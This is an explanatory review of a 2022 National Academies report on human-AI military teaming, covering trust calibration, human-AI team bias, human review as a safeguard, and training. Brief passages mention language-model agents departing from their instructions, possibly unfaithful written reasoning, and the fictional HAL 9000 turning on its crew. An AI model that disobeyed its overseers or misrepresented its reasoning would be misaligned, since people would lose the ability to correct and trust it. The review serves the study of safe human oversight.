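An operator's mental model of a system goes out of date when the system learns from new data or its makers update it remotely with little notice. For example, a route-planning system that used to keep convoys away from villages might start sending them through villages because this had saved time on recent missions. An officer who had read the system's same reasons for its routes for months, and had stopped checking them, could easily miss the change.

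In Research Objective 5-7, the committee asked for ways to tell people quickly when and how a system's behaviour has changed, perhaps by comparing the new behaviour with what they already understand. For example, an officer would get a short notice that routes may now pass through villages, instead of having to discover this from a map. Such notices are difficult to automate because the software would have to identify which of many small changes matter to the officer.

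Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, makes explanation even harder. These networks produced much of the recent improvement in AI, but people cannot easily inspect how they reach their results. Language models can write out their reasoning, but researchers now have to ask whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The committee thought a full causal explanation of deep learning systems might be impossible. For some tasks, simpler models that people can read directly are an alternative. For the rest, the committee expected the military might eventually have to decide when it is justified in using a system that nobody can explain.

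## Trust and its calibration

Researchers usually treat deciding when to follow an AI system's advice as a problem of trust calibration, which means matching a person's trust in the system to what it can do. The 2022 committee shared that aim but concluded that good calibration is not enough to make a person and an AI system perform well together.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on trust in machines builds on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. An officer who can check a computer's fuel table in a few seconds hardly needs to trust it. But if route-planning software has compared thousands of routes and she has time to check only two, she has to decide whether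 to trust it, and a mistake could strand a convoy.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. Lee and See used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions. Other factors also affect reliance. The officer may trust the planner but work out the route by hand because setting up the software would take too long. Or she may doubt the planner but use it because she has four other jobs to do. How often she accepts its advice is therefore an imperfect measure of her trust.

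In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two errors people make in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on automation that is not fit for the job, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See described the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. As an example of disuse, they described operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

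Too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse, but getting the average level right does not prevent either. If an AI planner is right 95 percent of the time on open ground and 50 percent of the time in mountains, an officer who trusts it about equally in both has what Lee and See called poor resolution, because her trust barely changes when the planner's ability does. They also wanted trust to be specific. The officer might trust the planner's fuel estimates but not its guesses about the enemy, and trust both less on a day when the sensors are faulty.

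People base their trust in a system on what it has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Lee and See called these performance, process and purpose, and thought trust based on only one of them could be fragile. An officer who knows only that a planning system has been right fifty times cannot interpret its first mistake. If she also knows that its designers built it for roads, she can discount its advice on river crossings and keep using it for roads.

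A general inclination to trust machines does not necessarily make people careless. Lee and See described a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 percent of automation failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 percent for the others. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but Lee and See thought this needed more study.

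### Experiments on showing a system's confidence

People can in principle adjust their trust from case to case if a system displays its confidence in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

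Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. McGuirl and Sarter concluded that this kind of display can improve calibration and so help the pilot and machine perform better together.

The National Academies cite this experiment and two others as evidence that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. This is odd, since calibration and performance improved together in the experiment. The result does not support the committee's claim, though it does not contradict it either, because calibration could help in one task and not in another.

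Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) provide better support in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

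In each case the participant made a prediction and then chose between that prediction and the AI model's. Some participants saw the model's prediction before choosing, and others did not. Half of all participants also saw how often the model was right in similar cases, for example nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures were accurate. They selected equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, so that participants saw many cases in which the model was unsure.

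Showing participants the model's confidence improved the calibration of their trust. When the model's confidence was above 80 percent, participants who could see the figure switched to the model's prediction more often than those who could not. Without the figures, participants switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not. But the figures did not make participants' final answers more accurate. Participants had been right 65 percent of the time on their own and the model 75 percent, and even when the model was unsure, participants' own predictions were no better than the model's.

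A second experiment replaced the confidence figures with explanations, in the form of a chart showing how much each fact had pushed the model's prediction towards a high or low income. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to become more cautious when no fact stood out, but they found no effect on calibration and no gain in accuracy. But only nine people saw the explanations, and the researchers compared them with groups of the same size from the first experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

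Confidence figures can also lead people to see things that are not there. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a hidden target in simulated radar images shown for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present, which matched how often there was one. When the images were clear and the aid was 75 percent confident, students reported a target in an average of 18.4 out of 24 images. Targets were present in 18, so on average students agreed with the aid about as often as they should have.

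But students often agreed with the aid in the wrong cases. At 75 percent confidence, they reported a target in 63 percent of the clear images that had none, compared with 36 percent when they had no aid. These averages imply that they were right in about 17 of the 24 images, whereas someone who always reported a target would have been right in 18. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was at least 50 percent, students also agreed more often with an aid described as an advanced "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR" than with a supposedly obsolete one, although targets were equally common with both.

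### When calibrated trust adds nothing

Zhang and colleagues suspected that calibration had not helped because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. To see why this matters, suppose an AI system labels 100 radar contacts, 80 with high confidence and 20 with low confidence. Of the high-confidence labels, 76 are right, and of the low-confidence labels, 10 are right. An officer with well-calibrated trust accepts the high-confidence labels and judges the other 20 contacts herself. The table compares two officers who do this.

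| Correct labels | AI system | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 80 contacts where the AI system is confident | 76 | 72 | 60 |
| On the 20 contacts where it is unsure | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Total when working alone | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| Total when the officer's trust is calibrated | – | 86 | 94 |

Officer A sees only the radar picture that the AI system uses, so a contact that is unclear to the system is also unclear to her. Her trust is as well calibrated as Officer B's, but her team gets 86 labels right, the same number the AI system would get right alone. Officer B also hears reports from observers on the ground. She is the worse judge overall, but her team gets 94 labels right because she does well on the contacts that the AI system often mislabels.

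Neither officer corrects the four mistakes that the AI system made with confidence. To find them, either officer would have to question advice she has good reason to accept, and people who check an AI system tend to repeat its errors.

Like Officer A, most of Zhang's participants saw the same facts that the model had learned from. The researchers tried to give some of them an advantage by training a version of the model without marital status, the most useful fact, and telling them that the model lacked it. But that version was still right 83 percent of the time in testing, against 84 percent for the full model, so knowing marital status gave people little to contribute.

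Teams can also become more accurate without any improvement in calibration. Zhang and colleagues discussed an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI system was right 87 percent of the time and people only 51 percent. Explanations made people accept the system's answers more often, whether or not the answers were correct. Accuracy still rose because the system was right much more often than the people were. Almost any persuasive display can therefore look useful in an experiment where the system is far more accurate than the people using it.

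The committee went a little too far when it quoted the conclusion that "trust calibration does not matter" if a person and a machine perform well and badly on the same cases. Zhang's participants could choose only between their own answer and the model's, but an officer who knows that a label is no better than a coin toss may be able to wait for another radar sweep, ask for a second sensor or hold fire. Calibration would then help Officer A too, because she would know when to look for more information.

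### Situation structures

The conclusion the committee quoted comes from a 2021 article by two of its members, Erin Chiou and John Lee. The chapter on trust relies heavily on this article and reprints its main diagram. In what Chiou and Lee call a relational account, trust develops through repeated interactions and depends on the choices each side faces. They describe those choices with situation structures, usually two-by-two tables, from the theory of interdependence that Harold Kelley and John Thibaut published in 1978.

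Suppose an officer controls one drone for an army unit, and an AI system controls another for an air unit. The drones could find a missile launcher that threatens both units, but only by working together. Each drone could instead stay and protect its own unit. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the value of the result to the officer's unit and the second is its value to the air unit. In this example, the AI system has only the goals that the air unit has given it.

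| | AI system sends its drone | AI system keeps its drone |
|---|---|---|
| Officer sends her drone | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Officer keeps her drone | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both units do best if both drones go, but the officer's unit gets nothing if hers goes alone. Let *p* be the probability that the AI system sends its drone. Sending hers is worth 4*p* on average, and keeping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. She should send it only if *p* is more than two-thirds. For example, she should send it if the AI system sends its drone 80 percent of the time, but not if it does so half the time.

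Calibration still matters here because she needs a good estimate of *p*. But an accurate estimate of 50 percent would lead her to keep her drone, and the launcher would stay hidden. To get the better result, someone has to make the AI system's cooperation more likely, or at least more certain.

Now suppose that keeping a drone while the other goes is worth 5 instead of 3. Keeping it is better for the officer's own unit whatever the AI system does. No estimate of *p* would change this, although the two units would gain the most in total if both drones went. To send her drone, she would have to put the joint mission ahead of her unit's immediate interest, perhaps because she expects the air unit to do the same for her next time. The National Academies reserve "cooperation" for this kind of sacrifice and use "coordination" for the timing and arrangement of joint decisions.

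The same reasoning can justify relying on an AI system that does a job worse than a person would. If an officer sorts messages slightly more accurately than the software but is the only person who can plan an evacuation, she should let the software sort them. Her choice would look like a mistake in an experiment that measured only sorting accuracy.

In Research Objective 7-1, the committee proposed using situation structures to compare experiments and explain why their results differ. It also wanted field studies of which structures occur in real operations. That work is essential because the recommendation depends on the numbers in the table, which commanders rarely know.

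### Directability and responsivity

The standard approach to a trust problem is to give the person better information about the system. In the relational account, what each side can do to influence the other also matters. The National Academies quote Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw's definition of directability, which covers both the ability to influence others and openness to their influence. In the drone example, the officer might be able to tell the AI system to launch first, and once its drone was in the air, she would no longer have to estimate whether it would launch.

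Transparency helps an operator less if she cannot also direct the AI system. A display might show clearly that the system was about to keep its drone back, but she could only watch. The committee therefore asked, in Research Objective 7-2, how directability affects trust. It also thought that a capable AI system might sometimes need to direct people, which is harder to reconcile with human authority.

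The committee suggested that "responsivity" might be a more useful aim than transparency or explanation. In Chiou and John Lee's definition, responsivity is how effectively the automation adapts to the person and the situation. Chiou has since tried to make the idea measurable with another co-author, Jessica Lee. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, grouped 15 issues that can affect an operator's trust under five working criteria:

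- Ability means that the system has what it needs for the task and promptly reports when it does not.
- Human-centredness means that it anticipates a person's needs and notices when they have missed something important.
- Collaboration means that it is clear who is doing which task, and that the system takes the initiative when appropriate.
- Contextualisation means that the system keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own abilities.
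- Prioritisation means that it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person working with it.

A system that met the last criterion might disobey the officer beside it to follow the commander's plan. That may be right for the mission, but it complicates the claim that responsivity gives people more meaningful control, because the officer would lose some control to the commander.

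Chiou and Lee found 2,981 articles that might bear on their criteria and set aside 315 for close reading. They reported substantial support for each criterion, though more for some of the 15 issues than for others. They had not yet turned the criteria into a scoring system or tested it with people. The calibration view is narrower, since it mostly concerns one person supervising one machine, but it has stronger evidence. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study stalled less often when they had better information, and nobody has yet tested the five criteria in a comparable way. Chiou and Lee accept that people need the right information at the right time, so designers can treat responsivity as an addition to calibration rather than a replacement.

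### Cooperation as a measure of trust

Most experiments infer trust from reliance or compliance, such as how often a person follows an aid's advice. In Research Objective 7-3, the National Academies propose measuring cooperation as well. One method is to observe what psychologists call a strain test, in which one partner can help the other only by giving something up. For example, an AI system might give up its time on a shared computer so that an officer's urgent calculation gets done. If it does, her trust in it should grow, and researchers could then see whether she helps it later, without interrupting the work with a questionnaire.

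Cooperation, like reliance, is an imperfect measure of trust, because it is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. An officer may send her drone because she trusts the AI system, because a superior ordered her to, or because she has no other use for it. Situation structures can help separate these explanations. In the first version of the drone table, sending the drone makes sense only if she thinks the AI system will probably send its own, so her choice reveals something about her trust. Her choice would reveal nothing about her trust if sending the drone were the better option whatever the AI system did.

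### Distrust and trust after a failure

Lee and See defined distrust as trust that falls short of a system's ability, which puts trust and distrust on one scale. The committee thought they might be separate. An officer who learns that an AI planner is wrong more often than she believed will trust it less, but she can still use its record to decide when to follow it. If she suspects that an enemy has broken into the planner, she starts looking for signs of deception instead of reasons to rely on it. Its record is no longer much help, because the enemy may have changed only the advice that matters and left the routine advice alone.

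The committee offered this switch between modes as a working hypothesis. It cited several studies in which trust and distrust behaved as related but separate attitudes. It also noted that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, which differences in their general inclination to trust do not explain well. Many researchers have been unable to test the idea because their questionnaires treat distrust as the low end of trust. In Research Objective 7-4, the committee asked for measures that separate the two.

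Failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust may take time to recover. Suppose an officer's trust rises by one point each time a system is right and falls by ten each time it is wrong. If the system is right nine times out of ten, her trust would fall by one point every ten uses, and she would eventually stop trusting it. Her distrust would be poorly calibrated if the errors were trivial, but reasonable caution if each one could kill people.

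A single measurement of trust at the end of an experiment would miss how trust changes over time. In Research Objective 7-5, the National Academies call for models of these changes and point to the psychologist John Gottman, who used differential equations to predict the outcomes of marriages from how couples communicated. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, similarly hold that people need to recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

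### Trust that spreads through a network

People often form an opinion of a system before they use it. Lee and See included gossip and reputation among the influences on trust, and the committee expected these to matter more as AI systems took on more independent roles. If a logistics officer praises an AI planning tool, an air operations officer who respects her may start to trust it too. But she may have come to trust it only for fuel estimates, while he needs it to choose targets. That detail is easily lost when she passes on her opinion. Distrust can spread in the same way after a failure that affected only one unit.

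Experiments with one person and one machine cannot show these effects. In Research Objective 7-6, the committee asked for studies of teams of three to eight members, of several teams working together, and of larger networks. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* reports that researchers have since taken up related questions, including how an AI system affects trust between the people in a team and whether it matters if most of the members are AI systems.

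### When the team does not share a goal

Lee and See's definition of trust refers to an individual's goals, while the definition of a team assumes that its members work towards a common goal. The National Academies warn that most research on trust assumes shared goals, although goals can diverge quickly in combat. In his review of the report, Ryan Quandt described soldiers who must secure a position and pilots who must first destroy a target there. These goals are compatible until the enemy abandons the target, and then both groups need new goals. If only the pilots know that the enemy has left, the soldiers will wait for an air strike that no longer serves a purpose.

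An AI system can create the same difficulty when it works well, because, as the committee pointed out, people may distrust a system that acts on more information than they have. Suppose an AI planner moves two drones away from an officer's unit because sensors elsewhere have detected a larger threat. The officer sees only that her soldiers have lost their protection. If she has time and the right security clearance, an explanation may show her that the decision was sound, but it will not remove the conflict, because she is still responsible for soldiers who are now in greater danger.

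The committee used HAL 9000, the fictional computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate why people should examine the assumption that they and an AI system share goals. It also observed that a truly independent agent could presumably disobey its orders, and developers have since had to deal with language-model agents that depart from their instructions. The planner in the drone example, however, has followed the commander's priorities over the officer's without malfunctioning or disobeying anyone. The officer could trust it to the right degree and still want to stop it. The committee left the ethics of such decisions aside and asked how people and AI systems could negotiate their goals when time is short.

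## Bias passed from AI systems to the people who check them

An officer who trusts an AI system exactly as much as it deserves can still accept its bad advice, because the advice affects how she looks at the evidence. The National Academies discuss this effect in Chapter 8 of the 2022 report and conclude from it that "humans cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations".

The conclusion matters because a human check is the usual protection against faulty software. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) called keeping a person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for systems that fail in situations their designers did not foresee. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says this is fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

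### Biases in people and in software

The National Academies describe a decision bias as a systematic preference for certain information or options that departs from rational choice. With anchoring, for example, people stay too close to the first estimate they hear. With confirmation bias, they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They may also choose differently when the same options are worded differently (framing), or think an event likely because they easily remember a similar one (availability). These habits save time and effort. The committee noted that no single theory explains them all and that nobody knows how they first develop, so researchers know little about how to overcome them.

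Bias enters an AI system through its data and its designers' choices. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found in 2021 that an average of 3.4 percent of the labels in ten widely used datasets were wrong. Missy Cummings, a committee member, and a co-author identified at least ten subjective decisions by designers that could affect the quality of a machine-learning system. The committee found no accepted standard for assessing such decisions. It also counted over-generalisation as bias, such as when a system trained on one enemy's tactics does badly against another's. This broad use of the word covers most of the ways a system can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

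Human-AI team bias arises when an error in the system's advice causes an error in the person's judgement. Suppose the people who labelled a set of aerial photographs marked several fuel trucks as missile launchers, and a system trained on those photographs reports a launcher in a new photograph of a wood. An officer who saw only the new photograph might call the object a truck, but one who has read the system's report looks for a launch tube and may mistake a shadow for one.

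The committee described the officer and the system as working in series, meaning that she starts from the system's answer and gathers evidence for or against it, so the system's error biases her judgement. If they worked in parallel, each would judge the photograph separately and they would then compare answers. The committee cited a 1995 study by Kibbe and McDowell in which image analysts with a target-recognition system rarely did better than either did alone. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that air traffic controllers performed better unaided than with an imperfect conflict detector.

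### How pilots came to choose a bad route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute an aircraft in four cases of bad weather. Ten pilots had to sketch every new route on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began.

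In the third case, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the chance that the storms would grow and merge. A western route was safer, although it had some moderate turbulence near the end. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made certain choices in the first three cases.

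| Choice | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: a slower route south of a storm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The pilots who chose the poor route in case 3 did more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several of the nine drew the western route, saw the turbulence forecast, rejected the route for that reason alone and went back to the computer's suggestion. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label to guide designers.

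Case 1 suggests a better explanation. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the point where the route turned past the storm. There they could see how close the shorter route came to the storm, and most of them left more room in case the forecast was wrong. Pilots who were given a suggested route mostly looked at the national map, where the route seemed clear of the storm. Every route the pilots chose in this case was acceptable, but in case 3 the same lack of attention to uncertainty could have been dangerous.

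The suggestions helped in case 2. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Three of the pilots who only sketched had not looked at the wind map.

The evidence from case 3 is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for the difference among one, three and four pilots out of ten. The chi-square test they used in other cases gives a *p*-value of about 0.30 here, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The differences in cases 1 and 2 were statistically significant.

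The committee cited this experiment and two others to support its statement that people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors when an AI system gives wrong advice than when it gives none. It did not explain the range. In case 3, the share of pilots choosing the poor route rose by 30 percentage points, from 10 to 40 percent, but it also quadrupled. The range cannot be used reliably in a safety calculation until someone establishes whether it measures absolute or relative increases.

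### How a cue can hide a more important target

Correct advice can also cause errors. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested 16 people, half of them military, in a room with images of hilly terrain on its walls. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow in the display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier.

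A tenth of the trials also included a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it, but the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over the other targets, and they made it stand out more against the terrain.

The arrows made participants much faster at finding mines, with no reliable change in accuracy. Participants reported the nuclear device 72 percent of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53 percent when it was near a tank with an arrow pointing to it. Each trial ended after one report, so a participant who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no chance to find the device. An officer who confirms a launcher that an AI system has flagged, and then moves on to the next image, could miss an unflagged launcher in the same way.

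Tanks and soldiers also look different, which may explain part of the gap. In *Target cuing in visual search*, the 1999 article the committee cited, the same researchers reported this trade-off in two experiments and found it was smaller with a hand-held display. The 1998 experiment supports the committee's statement that people miss targets the system has not cued. It did not test the committee's statement that people choose a cued target even when the cue is wrong, because the arrows in the experiment were always right.

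### What a human check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the bias could weaken a human check. The figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 percent of them are wrong. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of those errors, independently of the system, the share of wrong recommendations that get through is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 10 in 1,000.

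Now suppose that seeing the advice first raises her miss rate to 60 percent. The share becomes

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 60 in 1,000.

An engineer who assumed that the reviewer's errors were independent of the system's would expect only a sixth of the failures that actually occur. He would get that figure by multiplying the system's error rate by the reviewer's error rate when she works alone. He instead needs to know what share of the system's errors she misses after seeing its answer, which he could measure by planting known errors among the recommendations she reviews. Even a reviewer who never sees the system's advice may miss more than 10 percent of its errors, because some cases are hard for both of them.

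Adding a second reviewer who sees the same advice would help less than it might seem. If she also missed 60 percent of the errors, and her misses did not depend on her colleague's, 36 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 would still get through. If both reviewers worked independently of the system, only one would.

In the biased example, the reviewer still removes 40 of the system's 100 errors, leaving 60. But if she also wrongly overrules 5 percent of its 900 correct recommendations, she adds 45 errors, for a total of 105, more than the system would have made alone. Anyone who counts human review as a safeguard therefore has to measure both how many errors the reviewer catches and how many she introduces.

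### When people catch the system's errors

People do catch many machine errors. In the flight-planning experiment, six of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions avoided the poor route, compared with nine of the ten who never saw a suggestion. This is compatible with the committee's conclusion, because reviewers can catch some of a system's errors even when it influences their judgment.

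People can catch a system's errors with knowledge it lacks, but only if they use that knowledge. The 30 professional pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying and could have known that a forecast of summer storms in Texas might be wrong. Those who had to examine the route leg by leg were more likely to apply such knowledge. Layton and colleagues also traced some bad choices to pilots who rejected a route for a single fault without comparing the alternatives as a whole. Reviewers are thus more likely to catch an error when their task makes them look at the relevant evidence and when they have time to compare complete options. Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles showed that displaying the system's reasons can help.

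### Ways to keep the reviewer's judgement separate

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. The National Academies cite the flight-planning experiment as evidence that this order affects the quality of decisions, but the experiment didn't require any group to commit to a route before seeing the computer's. Pilots who could ask for a suggestion chose the poor route almost as often as those who received one immediately. Withholding suggestions altogether can also lead to poor routes. In case 3, one pilot who only sketched routes went around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required.

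A critiquing system comes closer to letting the person answer first, because it comments on the person's own answer. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested one with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies. Those with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases than those with no computer support (*p* < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that such a system can help, but it doesn't show that criticism works better than advice given first, since the comparison group received neither. The method also needs time, and a commander with ten seconds to act may not be able to form her own answer.

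Showing several options might make people compare them. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, though they warned that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed. According to the National Academies, Friesen and colleagues found some support for the idea in 2021. Helicopter pilots tended to follow a single suggested path even when better ones were available, but were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed constraints and several possible paths. Showing several options may also slow decisions. Selcon found in 1990 that people decide much more slowly when a system is about equally confident in several options.

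Changing how the system expresses its confidence has helped less. In Endsley and Kiris's 1994 experiment, people decided slightly faster when the system rated its confidence as high, medium or low than when it gave no rating. Most other ways of showing confidence slowed them down, and the system's advice did not significantly improve their performance.

There is little evidence that training reduces human-AI team bias. Chapter 8 cites no experiment in which it did, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance. Job experience alone may therefore not be enough, but practice at finding planted errors could still work.

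In Research Objective 8-4, the committee proposed an AI system that predicts a person's biases and adjusts its own responses to them, an approach researchers were already studying in cybersecurity. Such a system would have its own biases, so the person would have another influence to check. The committee raised a similar difficulty in Research Objective 8-1, asking how much control a person should have over detecting AI bias when that person may also be biased.

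### Enemies who exploit the bias

An enemy can attack the person, the AI system or both. Criminals already exploit human biases when they send false messages to obtain passwords. Attackers can also make small changes to an image that cause a machine-learning system to misidentify it. The National Academies point out that people can easily recognise what such an image shows, so a system built to strengthen security may weaken it. But an officer checking the system's label has this advantage only if she looks at the image without assuming the label is right.

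If an enemy can fool the AI system at will, its usual error rate of 10 percent offers no protection. With the illustrative miss rates above, six in ten attacks would get past a reviewer influenced by the AI's advice, compared with one in ten for an independent reviewer. The share could be higher than six in ten, because the enemy can attack when the reviewer has too many alerts to examine any of them closely.

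In Research Objective 8-2, the committee asked for research on these weaknesses in multi-domain operations and on how defenders could exploit an attacker's own biases. Research Objective 8-3 concerns systems trained on small or sparse datasets, which are common in military work because some situations rarely occur. An enemy who works out which situations are missing from the data could create one.

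## Training, measurement and the 57 research objectives

The National Academies found plenty of material for training human teams but none made for teams that include AI. Practice at finding planted errors might help officers catch an AI system's mistakes, for example, but nobody had worked out how to train them. Chapter 9 of the 2022 report describes the research needed to develop training for human-AI teams, and Chapter 10 covers how the military should design, test and maintain the AI systems.

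### What people must learn about an AI teammate

The committee distinguished taskwork, the knowledge and skill a job requires, from teamwork, knowing how to do the job with others. An officer who joins a planning team with an AI system has to learn her own role, what the AI system is, and how to work with both it and the other people. The committee feared that this might overwhelm her. It asked in Research Objective 9-1 what the training should contain, including whether she needs lessons on what an AI system can do.

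Some of the training would have to correct people's expectations of AI teammates. A 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues found that people often wanted AI teammates to be at least as good as human ones. The National Academies considered this unrealistic because the AI systems of the time could not do many basic parts of teamwork. Research Objective 9-3 is to develop training that covers a system's limits as well as the procedures for using it.

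Corey Fallon and a colleague at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried something similar with software that classifies images. They showed a small group of people selected examples from the software's training data, including some it had classified wrongly. People learned which visual features led to errors and could then predict how the software would perform. This is encouraging, although predicting errors in a lesson is easier than noticing them during a busy shift.

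The timing of training also matters. The National Academies suggested training people in briefings before a mission and debriefings afterwards, when they are less busy. Early guidance seems to help too. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people an unfamiliar logistics task and an AI partner. Participants who started with guided practice in using the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and they tended to score higher.

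The committee wanted the whole team to train together as well as in parts. Suppose an army officer and a logistics officer each learn to use an AI planner alone. Each may assume that the other checks the planner's fuel estimates, and neither will discover the mistake until they work together. People also change their habits to suit an AI teammate, as the crews with the synthetic pilot did. Cooke adds in *The Future Workforce* that, with practice, team members come to share knowledge of their goals and situation, so they can coordinate without stating everything explicitly.

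The AI system is harder to include in this learning. The committee judged that AI systems did not understand teamwork, and that training would have to focus on taskwork until developers built basic concepts of teamwork into the software. Until then, the people on the team would do most of the adapting.

A course that suits one team may not suit another. The National Academies cite work by McNeese and colleagues in which performance varied with the ratio of people to AI teammates. Research Objective 9-5 therefore calls for materials that trainers can adapt to different teams, which might have two to ten members.

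### Practising with an AI system that fails

The committee reviewed three established ways to train human teams:

- In procedural training, the team repeats a standard response until it becomes routine.
- In cross-training, each member learns the duties of the others.
- In perturbation training, instructors disrupt the task so that the team has to find a new way to coordinate.

Procedural training suits work in which departing from the standard method is dangerous. Perturbation training may prepare a team better for surprises. The committee cited a 2010 study of human teams by Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and a colleague, in which perturbation training sometimes worked better than cross-training. Cooke was a member of the committee, and Gorman reviewed the report in draft. In Research Objective 9-2, the committee asked researchers to test all three methods again with AI teammates.

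The results may not carry over to human-AI teams. An officer can learn a colleague's job well enough to understand what the colleague needs from her, but she cannot learn to compare thousands of routes as an AI planner does. She could still practise planning a few routes by hand, which would also help her keep the skill. None of the six training objectives covers manual skill, even though the committee listed its loss among the five main effects of automation. The committee mentions skill retention only as something that design decisions affect.

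The committee thought teams should train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they can keep working when the system fails. Ordinary practice may not provide enough failures. Suppose an AI planner makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of exercises. The chance that a trainee sees no mistakes in 20 exercises is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Two-thirds of trainees would finish the course without ever having to correct the planner. Instructors can solve this by planting mistakes, but if they plant them in 5 of the 20 exercises, trainees may conclude that the planner is wrong a quarter of the time and start rejecting good advice. Instructors could tell trainees the real failure rate and plant mistakes only in conditions where the planner is known to be weak, such as mountainous terrain, so that trainees learn when to doubt it.

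Research Objective 9-6 covers training that builds trust. The committee wanted this training to calibrate trust as well as develop it, because a course that only raised trust could make officers worse at catching the planner's mistakes.

### When the system changes after training

The National Academies concluded that trainers would have to keep reassessing their courses because an AI teammate may keep learning new skills. For example, an officer may complete her training in January and receive a new version of her AI planner in March. If the new version handles mountains well but has become unreliable near rivers, she will still doubt it in the mountains and trust it near rivers.

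The committee did not propose a schedule for retraining users as a system changes. Retraining every user after every change would take too much time, so someone has to test each new version with users before its release and decide which changes alter what they need to know. The National Academies insist that good training cannot make up for poor design or inadequate testing.

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* examines whether people can efficiently learn the skills of working in a team with an AI agent, a basic question that was still under study in 2026.

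### Designing AI systems around their users

Human-systems integration starts with the context of use, meaning who will use a system, what else they are doing, and what situations can arise. The committee found that AI developers often did not study this. It cited a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues, who reported the case in 2020, found several causes in the clinics' conditions and workflows that the controlled tests had not revealed. They recommended studying a system in the field before and during technical tests.

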